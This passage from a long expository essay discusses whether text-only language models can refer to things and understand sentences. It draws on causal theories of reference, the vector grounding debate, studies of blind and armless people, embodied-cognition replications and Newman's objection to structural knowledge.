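Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, applied similar ideas to words for kinds of things. He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. Yet if he had pointed to an elm and said "This is a beech", he would have said something false, so his word "beech" must have referred to beeches. He explained that ordinary speakers defer to experts who can tell the trees apart. Most speakers can therefore refer to beeches without being able to pick them out, as long as someone in the community can.

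Being able to recognise and point to a thing also does not guarantee that a speaker refers to the right thing. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in rivers and taps is not H₂O but a different substance, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have picked out the same samples as "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each population had been talking about. A traveller from Earth who pointed at a glass of XYZ and called it water would have been mistaken, however good she was at recognising water at home.

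The two examples show that people can refer to a thing without being able to point to it, but not that referring to a thing is enough to understand sentences about it. Luke refers to Peano but may not know what "incomplete" means in his own sentence. Putnam thought that a competent speaker also needs a stereotype, a minimum of ordinary information such as that elms are trees. So even if the tap adviser's "valve" refers to valves, understanding requires something more. That might be referential competence, or it might be the ability to draw the right conclusions, which the adviser already has.

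### Do models inherit reference?

Mandelkern and Linzen compare a text message from Luke, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", with an ant trail in the sand that happens to look like the same words. Luke's message is about Peano, but the trail is not. Suppose that a language model learns from the sentence Luke read and produces the same claim. A sceptic will say that the model has received only the shapes of words, which do not determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the model has received words with a history. Luke's message is about Peano even though he has no access to that history either and is wrong about what Peano proved.

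For Mandelkern and Linzen, the answer then depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. Belonging might require drawing ordinary conclusions, such as that an elm is a tree, which language models do well. It might also require an intention, perhaps only an implicit one, to use words as other people do. A small child has this intention without ever having thought about reference, and ants don't have it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it, and they don't regard their argument as decisive. The argument also covers only whether the model's words refer, not whether the model refers to anything by using them.

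Koch tries to show that the intention is unnecessary. He assumes, to make his task harder, that models have no mental states at all, and argues roughly as follows:

1. Kripke required an intention in order to exclude people who take over a name but not its use, like the owner of the aardvark.
2. Anything else that ensures continuity with earlier use would therefore serve the same purpose.
3. Developers train models to use words as people use them in the training text, which ensures continuity.
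4. Once a speaker has learned a name, she keeps referring with it unless she decides to use it differently, and a system without intentions cannot decide that.
5. Therefore names in a model's output refer to what they refer to in its training text.

Step 3 describes only a tendency. A model may treat two people who share a name as one person, and then it isn't clear which of them its sentences are about. But a person who confuses two neighbours called John Smith has the same problem, and nobody concludes that the names she uses fail to refer in general.

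In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green attacks the same step. He calls Koch's strategy "needlessly controversial" because models do not use words in just the way people do. For example, someone on a beach can describe the ball in front of her as red, but a model cannot see a ball. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers that he never claimed that models work like people, only that they continue the same practice of using names. He adds that being unable to recognise the ball is no obstacle, since the point of the causal theory is that speakers need not be able to recognise what they name. This seems a good answer for names, but it is less clear that it works for a phrase such as "that ball", whose reference depends on the situation in which someone says it.

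Green prefers a simpler argument for a similar conclusion. A man who says a Swahili sentence aloud without understanding it has still produced Swahili words with their usual meanings, as long as he is sensitive to their grammar. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings too. Koch thinks this condition is too weak, because a cough that sounds like "go" is not the word "go" unless the person meant to say it. Green could answer that training takes the place of the intention, but he would then rely on the kind of assumption he criticised in Koch. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a third position, that a model's names are not links in human chains of communication, but its output can still be true or false.

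### Ants, vats and the charge of living off others

Putnam himself did not think that a machine could refer to things just because its makers had interacted with the world. The picnic ants come from his *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), which begins with a single ant whose trail happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam then discusses a machine that does well in written conversation but has no senses or limbs. He accepts that its programmers link it causally to apples, but considers the link far too weak for reference, since the machine's conversation about apples would not change if every apple vanished.

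An AI adviser is less isolated than that machine, because developers train new versions on newer text and users report what has happened. If the owner types that the tap is still dripping, the adviser's next answer will be different. Besides, Luke would still be referring to Peano even if he kept repeating his sentence no matter how the evidence about Peano changed. So a speaker can refer to a thing without being sensitive to its present state, though that sensitivity may matter for understanding.

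Putnam's most famous example in the book is a brain in a vat. A computer gives the brain all the nerve signals that a body would send, and Putnam stipulates that the brain has never had any contact with real trees, even through other people. It has experiences just like those of seeing and climbing trees. But Putnam argues that its word "tree" does not refer to trees, because trees have had nothing to do with how the brain uses the word. At most, the word refers to something in the computer.

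A language model differs from the brain in a vat because people who had seen trees wrote its training text. The vat is more of a problem for the view that experience alone connects words to things, since the brain has plenty of experience and can even point, or seem to itself to point. Mandelkern and Linzen offer a closer comparison. Their character Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He somehow learns to use it, and one day he writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that he has joined the community of speakers and means what he writes. The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because Izzy is human. Readers naturally assume that he wants to get out and intends to say so, but whether a model has such desires and intentions is in dispute.

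Critics reply that a link through other people is a way of living off their contact with the world. Harnad calls a model's words parasitic for this reason, and *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* argues that models do not solve the grounding problem but get around it with content that people have already grounded. The paper describes two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. On one route the person consults texts by other people, and on the other she asks a model that developers have trained on such texts. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that an ideal reader could draw from reliable human sources, and P_AI(h) the set of claims that the person draws from the model's answer. The model's answer is sound if

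P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that it contains nothing the human sources would not support. "Turn the valve clockwise" is in both sets. If the adviser adds that the owner's valve is behind the boiler, and nothing supports this, the added claim is a hallucination even if it happens to be true. A sound answer can also be false, when the human sources are wrong. People have a further connection to the world in this scheme, their own experience, and the model has none.

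Text-only models do depend on people, but dependence alone doesn't prevent reference. Luke can refer to Peano even though he depends completely on other people to do so. But Luke has had his own contact with many other things, whereas a text-only model depends on people for everything. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who argue that models' states can refer, agree that this is a substantial difference between models and living creatures.

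Harnad thinks a speaker needs some words of her own before she can borrow others, because she has to understand the explanations people give her. In Kripke's account, she can borrow a word without understanding any explanation, so she does not need words of her own first. The charge is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that models understand than to the claim that their words refer.

### The vector grounding problem

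Causal chains connect public words to things. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which circulated from 2023 and appeared in its final form in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the states inside a language model can also be about things. Those states are vectors, or lists of numbers. The paper argues that even in a model trained only on text, they can be about valves, for example, regardless of how people interpret them.

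Of the five senses of grounding, only the referential one connects the word "valve" to the valve itself. The other four rely on stored sights and movements, other words, what another speaker means, or the text of a manual, each of which must already be about valves. A few words, such as "and", may not need referential grounding, since they name nothing and their meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.

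Coelho Mollo and Millière then take two conditions for referential grounding from theories that philosophers developed for animal minds, known as teleosemantics:

- The internal state carries information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information and thereby helped the system succeed.

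The second condition is needed because something can carry information without representing anything. A puddle on the kitchen floor carries information about a leak, but it doesn't represent the leak and so can't misrepresent it. A history of selection makes misrepresentation possible because it gives things functions they can fail to perform. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and a heart that stops fails to perform that function. Likewise, some cells in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges. When such a cell fires and there is no edge, as happens in certain optical illusions, it misrepresents the scene.

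Text-only models can meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote about the world. Humans often rely on indirect links too. For example, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because in pretraining the model succeeds by predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to the later stages of training. Suppose human raters compare two answers about the leaking tap purely for accuracy. In one, the valve closes clockwise; in the other, anticlockwise. The raters prefer the first, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more probable, which strengthens the internal states that helped to produce the correct answer. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how valves work, not only on which words usually follow which. The states therefore acquire the function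 of carrying information about valves, and they fail to perform that function when they lead the model to output "anticlockwise". The model can make many mistakes and still have such states, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

They suggest, more tentatively, that pretraining alone may be enough in narrow fields such as board games. A model predicts legal moves better if it tracks the positions of the pieces, so training can select states for tracking them.

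The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if feedback, a fairly minor adjustment to an already impressive model, made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive an output is and whether it is about anything are separate questions. They even accept that if an untrained model's random parameters happened to match those of a trained model exactly, it would give the same answers, but its states would be about nothing because it has no training history. The owner of the tap would get the same correct instructions from both models, and nobody could tell from what the models do now which one has states that refer.

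According to this theory, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. A text-only model can meet both conditions without one. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of a language model that turns spoken orders into commands for a robot. Unless developers train the model further on whether the robot succeeds, its states refer to no more than they did before. Adding images doesn't automatically help either, since a model may learn only to match pictures with captions. Feedback from successful action can make a difference, as in recent robot systems trained on images, language and movements together. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some states in these systems persist because they help produce the right result in the world.

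Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this applies a theory from biology without the feature that made it plausible there. A frog that snaps at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, whatever anyone thinks of it. A model succeeds when people approve of its answers, so it gets its connection to the world from the raters. If the raters all believed that valves close anticlockwise, training would select for "anticlockwise". Cojocariu thinks a child can already recognise and deal with cats before she learns the word "cat", and the word attaches to that earlier connection. He thinks a model has no such connection for the word to attach to.

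The objection about raters is serious, but it doesn't refute the theory. Parents also correct children according to their own beliefs, which are sometimes false, and what the children learn is still about the world. Developers can also reward some answers without asking for anyone's opinion, for instance by running a program the model wrote to see whether it works. The objection does show that the argument is strongest where something other than approval decides whether an answer is right. Cojocariu's account of the child may well describe how humans learn "cat", but it doesn't show that there is no other way to learn it.

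Coelho Mollo and Millière state that a system can have internal states about the world without having a mind, understanding anything or being conscious, and they do not claim that models understand language. For example, the brain cells that detect edges don't understand edges. They could agree with a reader who commented on their summary that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Their theory leaves open whether understanding requires pointing. But if they are right, defenders of that requirement can no longer argue that a text-only model fails to understand because nothing inside it is about the world.

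Even if a model's states are about something, they may not be about what people would expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that these contents may be partly or wholly "alien", because training shapes a model very differently from the way life shapes a person. The state that becomes active when the adviser discusses valves might track valves, or some broader category for which English has no word. Quine's puzzle about the rabbit arises here too, but researchers can inspect and change the model's states to see how its answers change.

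### Reference as a pattern of use

Perhaps no single connection links a word to a thing. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) argues that the familiar picture of a word hooking onto an object makes reference seem too simple. Nobody can inspect such a hook in another person's mind. People judge that a plumber is referring to the shut-off valve because she uses the word appropriately, tells that valve apart from others, accepts corrections, answers questions and recognises when the conversation has returned to the same valve.

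Rhee attributes these abilities to a "referential profile", the descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and social habits that together direct a speaker towards something. The plumber's profile for "valve" includes the resistance of a stiff handle. The adviser's does not, but the adviser can still give descriptions, draw inferences and accept corrections. Rhee thinks training turns the traces of human practice in text into stable relations between numbers, which the model uses according to context, for example to distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. He calls any reference that results "derivative", and denies that models refer as humans do or understand what they say.

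In this account, pointing is one of many parts of a profile. That fits Wittgenstein's observation that a gesture explains a word only to someone who knows how to use words of that kind. It also makes the adviser's position easier to describe, since the adviser has some parts of a plumber's profile and lacks others. But a profile alone cannot determine what a word refers to. Before anyone knew chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have had matching profiles for "water", down to every memory and gesture, and still have been talking about different liquids. Rhee accepts that causal chains matter as well, and he needs them here to determine which liquid the word refers to. The profile concerns what a speaker can do with the word. Under the pointing requirement, a profile without sight or touch is not enough for understanding, but nothing in the theory of reference forces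 that conclusion.

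## What can people understand of things they have never perceived or handled?

Many people use words for things they have never seen or touched and never could. People born blind talk about colours, and people born without arms talk about shovelling snow. Psychologists have compared both groups with people who have had the usual experience to find out how much of a word's meaning depends on that experience.

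### A blind child told to look

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought no explanation could make a blind person understand light or colour. As Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, he reasoned that a blind man who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean their texture.

In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied how young blind children use words for seeing. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Learning Language Outside the Box*, sighted children told to "look up" turned their heads upwards even when blindfolded, while blind children reached up with their hands. When an adult told a blind three-year-old that she could touch a table but not look at it, she touched it lightly. When the adult said she could look, she ran her hands over its surfaces.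 For her, looking meant exploring by touch, and probably nobody had taught her this.

*A blind child's meaning for look* describes repeating the experiment with a totally blind three-year-old boy. He too explored objects with his hands when told to look at them, and he responded differently to "touch", "listen" and "taste".

These studies cover very few children, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that nobody can learn a given thing without sight. A blind child who looks with her hands has connected the word "look" to her own experience, so her knowledge of other people's sight is stronger evidence against Locke's view. At four, a blind girl called Kelli knew that physical things have colours, that thoughts do not, and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes.

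### Elephants with fur

Kim, Elli and Bedny tested 20 adults blind from birth, 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and another 35 sighted people online for comparison. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers then calculated how closely the two groups' piles matched. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs of animals in the same order of similarity, and 0 would mean no relation. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, using an index that rises towards 1 when everyone describes an animal's pile in the same few words.

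| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest feature to describe. Unlike sighted participants, they did not consistently sort the animals into piles of white, pink, black and grey, among others. If blind people learned what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

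Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe was the odd one out by shape, 65 percent of sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because it lacks a long neck and long legs. Of the blind participants, 63 percent chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought hippos have fur and 30 percent thought elephants do, which is a sensible guess about a mammal. Fifty-five percent thought sharks have scales, as most fish do. Sharks do have scales, but 75 percent of sighted participants answered "skin" because the scales are too fine to see easily.

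Locke would have explained the table differently. Blind people can use descriptions of shapes and textures because they have felt them, but they have never experienced colour. Kim and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out, and the two explanations are compatible. Someone who knows what wings and feathers feel like can infer that a flamingo has them, much as Harnad's learner works out "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't need contact with each kind of animal they talk about, but it doesn't contradict Harnad, who never said that they did.

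Both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently judged bears to be larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a 2025 study, found a similar pattern when blind and sighted people represented words with silent gestures. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted participants for animals, but just as often for things that people handle.

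People can be wrong about hippos' skin and still understand sentences about hippos, though. A woman who believes that hippos have fur can understand "The hippo is asleep in the river". Her belief must be about hippos for her to be wrong about them.

### The colour of polar bears

Colour is a harder test, because nothing a blind person can touch or hear is much like it. Yet adults blind from birth know that red is closer to orange than to blue.

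Marina Bedny's group published a larger study of colour in 2021, which Trott summarises in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. The researchers asked blind and sighted adults, about 20 in each group, to name a common colour of various objects and to judge how likely two randomly chosen objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Blind participants agreed with one another much less than sighted participants did about the colours of particular things. But both groups thought that two lemons or two stop signs would probably match and that two cars might well not. Blind participants gave somewhat lower ratings than sighted ones for natural things such as lemons, but this difference disappeared when the researchers described invented objects.

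Participants also explained why things have the colours they do. Most sighted people said that polar bears are white to blend in with snow. Some blind people said that polar bears are black to absorb heat in the cold. The fur is actually white, but the explanation is intelligent, and the skin under the fur is black. Locke's followers would expect a blind person to memorise facts such as "marigolds are yellow" without understanding them. Bedny, whom the National Eye Institute quotes in *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), thinks the reverse is closer to the truth, since conversation seems to pass on an understanding of colour better than it passes on arbitrary facts.

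In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours each of 60 kinds of manufactured object has. Blind people's guesses had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people's guesses. Both groups guessed that a book of fairy tales has more colours than an instruction manual. One blind participant explained that such books are for children, and that colours catch a child's attention. A text-only version of GPT-4 made similar guesses, although they matched people's guesses less closely than people's guesses matched one another.

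Colour still plays a smaller part in blind people's thinking than in sighted people's. Blind people who know that bananas are yellow tend to ignore colour when judging which fruits are alike. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, but hold it less strongly than sighted people.

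Suppose a blind woman hears "The red shirt is in the drawer". She cannot pick out the red shirt by herself, but she can ask somebody which one it is. If asking counts as picking out, the tap adviser can pick out the valve, since it can ask the owner about the fittings under the sink. If asking doesn't count, the strict pointing requirement implies that she does not understand the sentence. But it would be strange to say that, since she knows where to find the shirt, that sighted people can tell it from the blue one at a glance, and that it might look odd with her orange trousers.

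A defender of the requirement can answer that the speaker can pick out shirts and drawers, and that this is enough. But the defender then gives up the strict requirement for "red" and keeps only the modest one, that a speaker must be able to pick out some things. The defender can also reasonably say that the speaker's understanding of "red" is incomplete because she doesn't know what red looks like, but she still understands the word to some extent.

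### Hand actions without hands

When people watch someone use a hammer, parts of their brains that control their own hands become active. Some neuroscientists concluded that people recognise an action by silently imitating it. If so, people who have never had working arms should have trouble recognising what other people do with theirs.

In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) report eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation between individuals, these participants could understand, predict and remember arm movements as efficiently as other people.

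The same researchers later found a limit to this. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) tested eight people born without arms or with severely reduced ones, and 27 other adults. In one experiment, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. Participants watched a clip lasting a third of a second, then slightly longer ones, step by step, until they could name the action. The group without typical arms did at least as well as the comparison group, needing a median of 4.3 steps against 4.7.

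Another experiment showed the actor only as 12 moving dots of light at the head and main joints. The seven of the eight participants who had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, against 14 for the comparison group. They recognised leg actions about as well as the comparison group, at 18 against 17, and they recognised nearly all of the same arm actions in ordinary video. In an earlier paper on five of these people, Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded that vision alone could be enough even for the dots. They now think that silent imitation helps when an action is hard to make out, much as lip-reading helps in a noisy room.

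Those experiments are about recognising actions. In *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2019) studied words instead, showing French verbs to two people with severely reduced arms and to 20 others. Participants had to decide quickly whether each verb named a concrete action, such as running, or an abstract one, such as hoping. One of the two, a man of 53 who writes with a pen held in his foot but cannot use a hammer, had performed 116 of the actions in the analysis and never performed another 40. The other, a woman of 47, had performed 130 and never performed 28. The 20 others had performed all of them.

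If understanding "shovel" involves reviving memories of shovelling, the two should have done unusually badly with verbs for actions they had never performed, but neither did. Vannuscorps and Caramazza estimate that 64 percent of people would show a larger advantage for verbs for familiar actions than the man did, and 33 percent a larger one than the woman. But the margins of error are wide, from 27 to 92 percent for the man and from 4 to 75 percent for the woman, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The task is also rather shallow, since someone might know that shovelling is something people do with their bodies without knowing much else about it. The tests with mimed actions are more convincing, because participants had to say what the actress was doing.

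These results count against the view that people must have handled things or performed actions to understand sentences about them. Someone who could never turn a valve by hand can understand an instruction to turn one. But the participants could see, so they could pick out a person who was shovelling. The results therefore don't count against the view that understanding requires only the ability to point to things.

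### When illness separates the two competences

Brain damage can remove a person's ability to recognise things while leaving their knowledge of them largely intact. In the 1980s the psychologists Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch studied H.J.A., a man whose stroke had left him unable to recognise many common objects by sight. When they showed him a drawing of a carrot, he described a solid point and some feathery parts, and wondered if it was a brush. Yet he could explain from memory that a carrot is a root vegetable that people grow from seed and eat. In Marconi's terms, he had kept his inferential competence with "carrot" but lost much of his referential competence.

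Some patients show the opposite pattern. In 1976 the neurologist Kenneth Heilman and two colleagues described someone who could still name objects but understood very little of what people said. Such cases are rarer, and naming is only half of referential competence.

The two kinds of patient together suggest that inferential and referential competence depend on partly separate systems in the brain. That doesn't settle which of them understanding requires, but inferential competence seems to count for more when people judge whether such patients understand. Few would say that H.J.A. had stopped understanding "Carrots are good for soup". Many would hesitate to say that someone who can name a carrot on sight but knows nothing else about carrots understands the word.

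H.J.A. is a weaker counterexample to the pointing requirement than he seems, because he had recognised carrots for decades before his stroke and could still recognise many objects by touch. His case counts only against a version that requires being able to recognise things by sight now. The case of J.R., a patient whom Vannuscorps and Caramazza mention in their 2023 paper, is limited in the same way. Over three years, a disease damaged the parts of J.R.'s brain that control movement, making it harder and harder to carry out actions, but J.R. still recognised other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people do.

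### Does understanding replay experience?

In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed an influential version of the view that meaning depends on the body, his theory of perceptual symbols. On this theory, when someone sees and turns a tap, her brain stores parts of the resulting activity, such as its responses to the gleam of the metal and the resistance of the handle. Memories of many taps build up into what Barsalou called a simulator, which lets her think about a tap with none in view by partly re-creating those earlier states. The theory implies that she understands "Turn the tap" by faintly re-creating the experience of seeing and turning one, and that a text-only model has no such experience to re-create.

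Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported some of the best-known evidence for this view in 2002. People read sentences such as "Art handed you the pen", which describes a movement towards the reader, or "You handed Art the pen", which describes a movement away. To indicate that a sentence made sense, they had to move a hand towards or away from their body. They responded faster when the two directions matched, which Glenberg and Kaschak called the action-sentence compatibility effect. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds, about 9 percent of the average response time.

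Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, tried to reproduce the effect in 18 laboratories. Both Glenberg and Kaschak took part. The team published its analysis plan beforehand, in which it decided to treat any effect below 2.5 percent as negligible. After exclusions, 1,278 participants remained, 903 of them native English speakers. No laboratory found a reliable effect. Among the native speakers, the average effect was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about half a percent either way.

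*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a joint statement by researchers in the field, replies that the average hides two peaks, which appeared in almost every laboratory's results because some participants were faster when the directions matched and others were slower. The procedure was also complicated. These points may be worth following up, but slower responses don't support a theory that predicts faster ones. Cai, Qi and Fan (2025), in *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension*, still report an effect for sentences about other people, although its direction reversed when they led participants to take the recipient's point of view.

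Morey and colleagues correctly point out that other evidence for embodied theories, including brain scans, doesn't depend on this experiment. But even a reliable effect would leave open whether activity in the motor system is part of understanding or a result of it. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza made this objection in 2008. Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a signal for food, but nobody thinks they recognised the sound by salivating. Similarly, a reader may first understand "hand" as a verb, and that understanding may then activate the parts of her brain that move her arm.

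Mahon and Caramazza propose that concepts are abstract, meaning that the same concept can come from sight, touch or conversation. Sensory and motor information then adds detail to the concept on particular occasions. On this view, someone who lost all such information about hammers would still have a concept of a hammer, but a poorer one. This fits the case of the man who understands "hammer" without ever having used one, and it allows for the possibility that imitation helps people when they watch moving dots, as it seems to.

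Embodied theories also have trouble with abstract words, which are very common. Trott cites a calculation by Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter that any five words of ordinary language have a 73 percent chance of including one at least as abstract as "idea". Defenders suggest people understand such words through metaphors, for instance by thinking of time as movement when they say Christmas is approaching. Trott finds the suggestion promising but doubts it works for "fun" or "chance".

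Experience probably contributes to the meaning of many words, more to "velvet" than to "chance", and language supplies much of the rest. This view seems more likely than either extreme. If it is right, a text-only adviser would understand words to different degrees, "chance" better than "velvet".

### What if there were no senses at all?

Everyone in these studies had a body and several working senses. A blind woman who understands "red" has handled coloured objects, and the man who cannot use a hammer has watched people hammering. A defender of the acquisition claim can therefore say that the studies show people can understand such words without sight, or without using their hands, but do not show that they could do so without any contact at all.

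The American writer Helen Keller is a good example for the defender because she first grasped that things have names through touch. An illness left her deaf and blind at 19 months. In her autobiography, she describes how the realization came at six, when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other.

The reply is sound, but in the case of colour the defender has to explain what the remaining senses contribute. They do not tell a blind person what red is like, but they might provide something more general, such as the idea that there are lasting objects with properties and other people who perceive them. If that idea can come only from the senses, blind people's understanding of colour depends on touch and hearing. If a learner could have it from birth or get it some other way, the senses may not be necessary. Studies of people cannot show which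 is true, because no one has grown up without any senses.

Philosophers have therefore had to imagine such a person. The oldest well-known attempt is Avicenna's floating man, who perceives nothing but still affirms that he exists. In 1754, the French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac instead imagined adding senses one at a time to a statue that comes to life with only a sense of smell. When the statue first smells a rose, it has no idea of a rose or of anything outside itself. Condillac thought that only touch would teach it that there are external things.

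Chalmers (2023) sides with Avicenna in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, slides from a debate at New York University. He says that a being without senses could do arithmetic, think about itself, and form hypotheses about the outside world. He concludes that understanding in general doesn't require the senses, but that some kinds do, such as a full understanding of redness.

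The argument is less persuasive for thoughts about oneself than for arithmetic. Readers imagine Avicenna's man by imagining themselves in the dark, with minds formed by years of seeing and touching. If Condillac was right, a mind that had never sensed anything might be unable to think "I exist", because it would have nothing to distinguish itself from.

Even if Chalmers is right, a being cut off from everything would be unlikely to understand "Turn the valve clockwise". It might hypothesize that somewhere one thing blocks the movement of another, but it would have no reason to believe this and would never have heard the word "valve". Someone would have to give it language, and if they did so through text, that text would be its only contact with the world. A text-only model is the closest thing to such a being that anyone has built.

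## How much about the world can be learned from text alone?

What people write depends partly on how things are. Plumbers who describe replacing a washer mention shutting off the water before taking the tap apart, because doing it the other way round would flood the kitchen. People who describe the train journey from Rome to Milan mention Florence before Bologna, because the train gets to Florence first. Sentences like these partly reflect how events and places are ordered in the world, and a program that picks up that order can predict the next word better.

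In the early 2020s researchers looked inside language models for patterns that match relations in the world. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues reported in 2021 that the relations between colour words in text-only models partly matched how similar the colours look to people. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2, another text-only model, the names of thousands of places and found that a simple formula could estimate latitude and longitude from the numbers inside the network. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of legal moves from Othello games, without pictures of the board. They could still work out from its internal states which squares held which discs. When they altered those states to flip a disc, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

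In each case, however, the researchers supplied the connection to the world themselves. Gurnee and Tegmark derived their formula from places whose coordinates they already knew. The lists of Othello moves would be the same if everyone played with the board upside down, so the network could not have learned from them which edge was the top.

### Eight ways to read a compass

Suppose a woman has learned from text that "north", "east", "south" and "west" name four directions, that north is opposite south and east is opposite west, and that any other two are next to each other. She knows nothing else about them. She stands in a field with one tree ahead of her, one behind her and one on each side. How many ways of matching the words to the trees fit what she knows?

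If she knew nothing about opposites, there would be 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match the words to the trees. Because she knows which directions are opposite, there are only 4 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 8. "North" can go with any of the four trees, "south" must go with the tree opposite, "east" can go with either of the remaining two, and "west" must go with the last.

| Way | Ahead | Right | Behind | Left |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
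| 1 | north | east | south | west |
| 2 | west | north | east | south |
| 3 | south | west | north | east |
| 4 | east | south | west | north |
| 5 | north | west | south | east |
| 6 | east | north | west | south |
| 7 | south | east | north | west |
| 8 | west | south | east | north |

Now she reads that someone who faces north and turns right will face east. If she knows which hand is her right, only ways 1 to 4 are left, because in the others a right turn from north leads to west. Next she reads that the sun rises in the east. If she sees it rise behind the tree ahead of her, only way 4 fits both sentences.

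Each sentence helped because she could already connect one of its words with something in the field. If she knew "right" only as the opposite of "left", and "sunrise" only as the opposite of "sunset", she would have more words but still eight ways to place them. She could rotate or reflect the whole pattern, and the new words would move with the old ones. If she had seen one sunrise and knew her right hand from her left, she could work out which of the eight was correct.

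"Clockwise", which the tap adviser uses, is awkward for the same reason. In *The Ambidextrous Universe* (1964), Martin Gardner discussed how to explain left and right by radio to people on a distant planet who can't see anything that we can see. Physicists had long believed that the laws of nature do not distinguish left from right, in which case no experiment could help. But in 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues reported that electrons leave spinning cobalt nuclei more often in one direction than the other. A message could therefore tell the people on the planet how to find out which way is clockwise, but they would have to do the experiment.

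Most words are less interchangeable than "north" and "south", and even these two are not fully interchangeable. Penguins live in the south, polar bears in the north, and most people in the northern half of the world. Someone who knew the world well but not the language might work out which word meant "north" by comparing a library of text with what she knew. A text-only model can't make that comparison because it has only the text.

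### Newman's objection

The count of eight assumed that the four words name directions and that "opposite" means opposite. Without that assumption, things get much worse. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell had argued that people know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations between things and not what those things or relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing:

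1. In logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation.
2. Given enough things, someone can write a list of pairs among them with any pattern at all.
3. Therefore, to know only that some relation with a certain pattern exists is to know only that there are enough things.

For example, we can pair off four teaspoons in any way and call the members of each pair "opposite". The teaspoons then fit everything the woman in the field had learned about the compass before she read about the sun.

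Russell conceded in reply that he had not really meant that structure was all anyone knew. The usual response to the problem is that only some relations count, such as being in opposite directions, and not just any list of pairs. But then something other than the pattern has to determine which relations the words are about. That might be a person's experience of directions or, for a text-only model, the causal history of the words.

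Newman's objection therefore counts against the idea that a rich enough pattern of words could by itself determine what the words refer to. It doesn't count against Kripke's theory, which relies on history as well as pattern. The pattern can still be useful, because an adviser that has learned which actions lead to which results can tell the owner of the tap what to do next, and the owner can connect the words to the valve.

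### What Merrill and others proved

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a system could learn from text which expressions have the same meaning, even if it never learned what that meaning was. They used computer code as their model, in which programmers sometimes write assertions that two expressions are equal.

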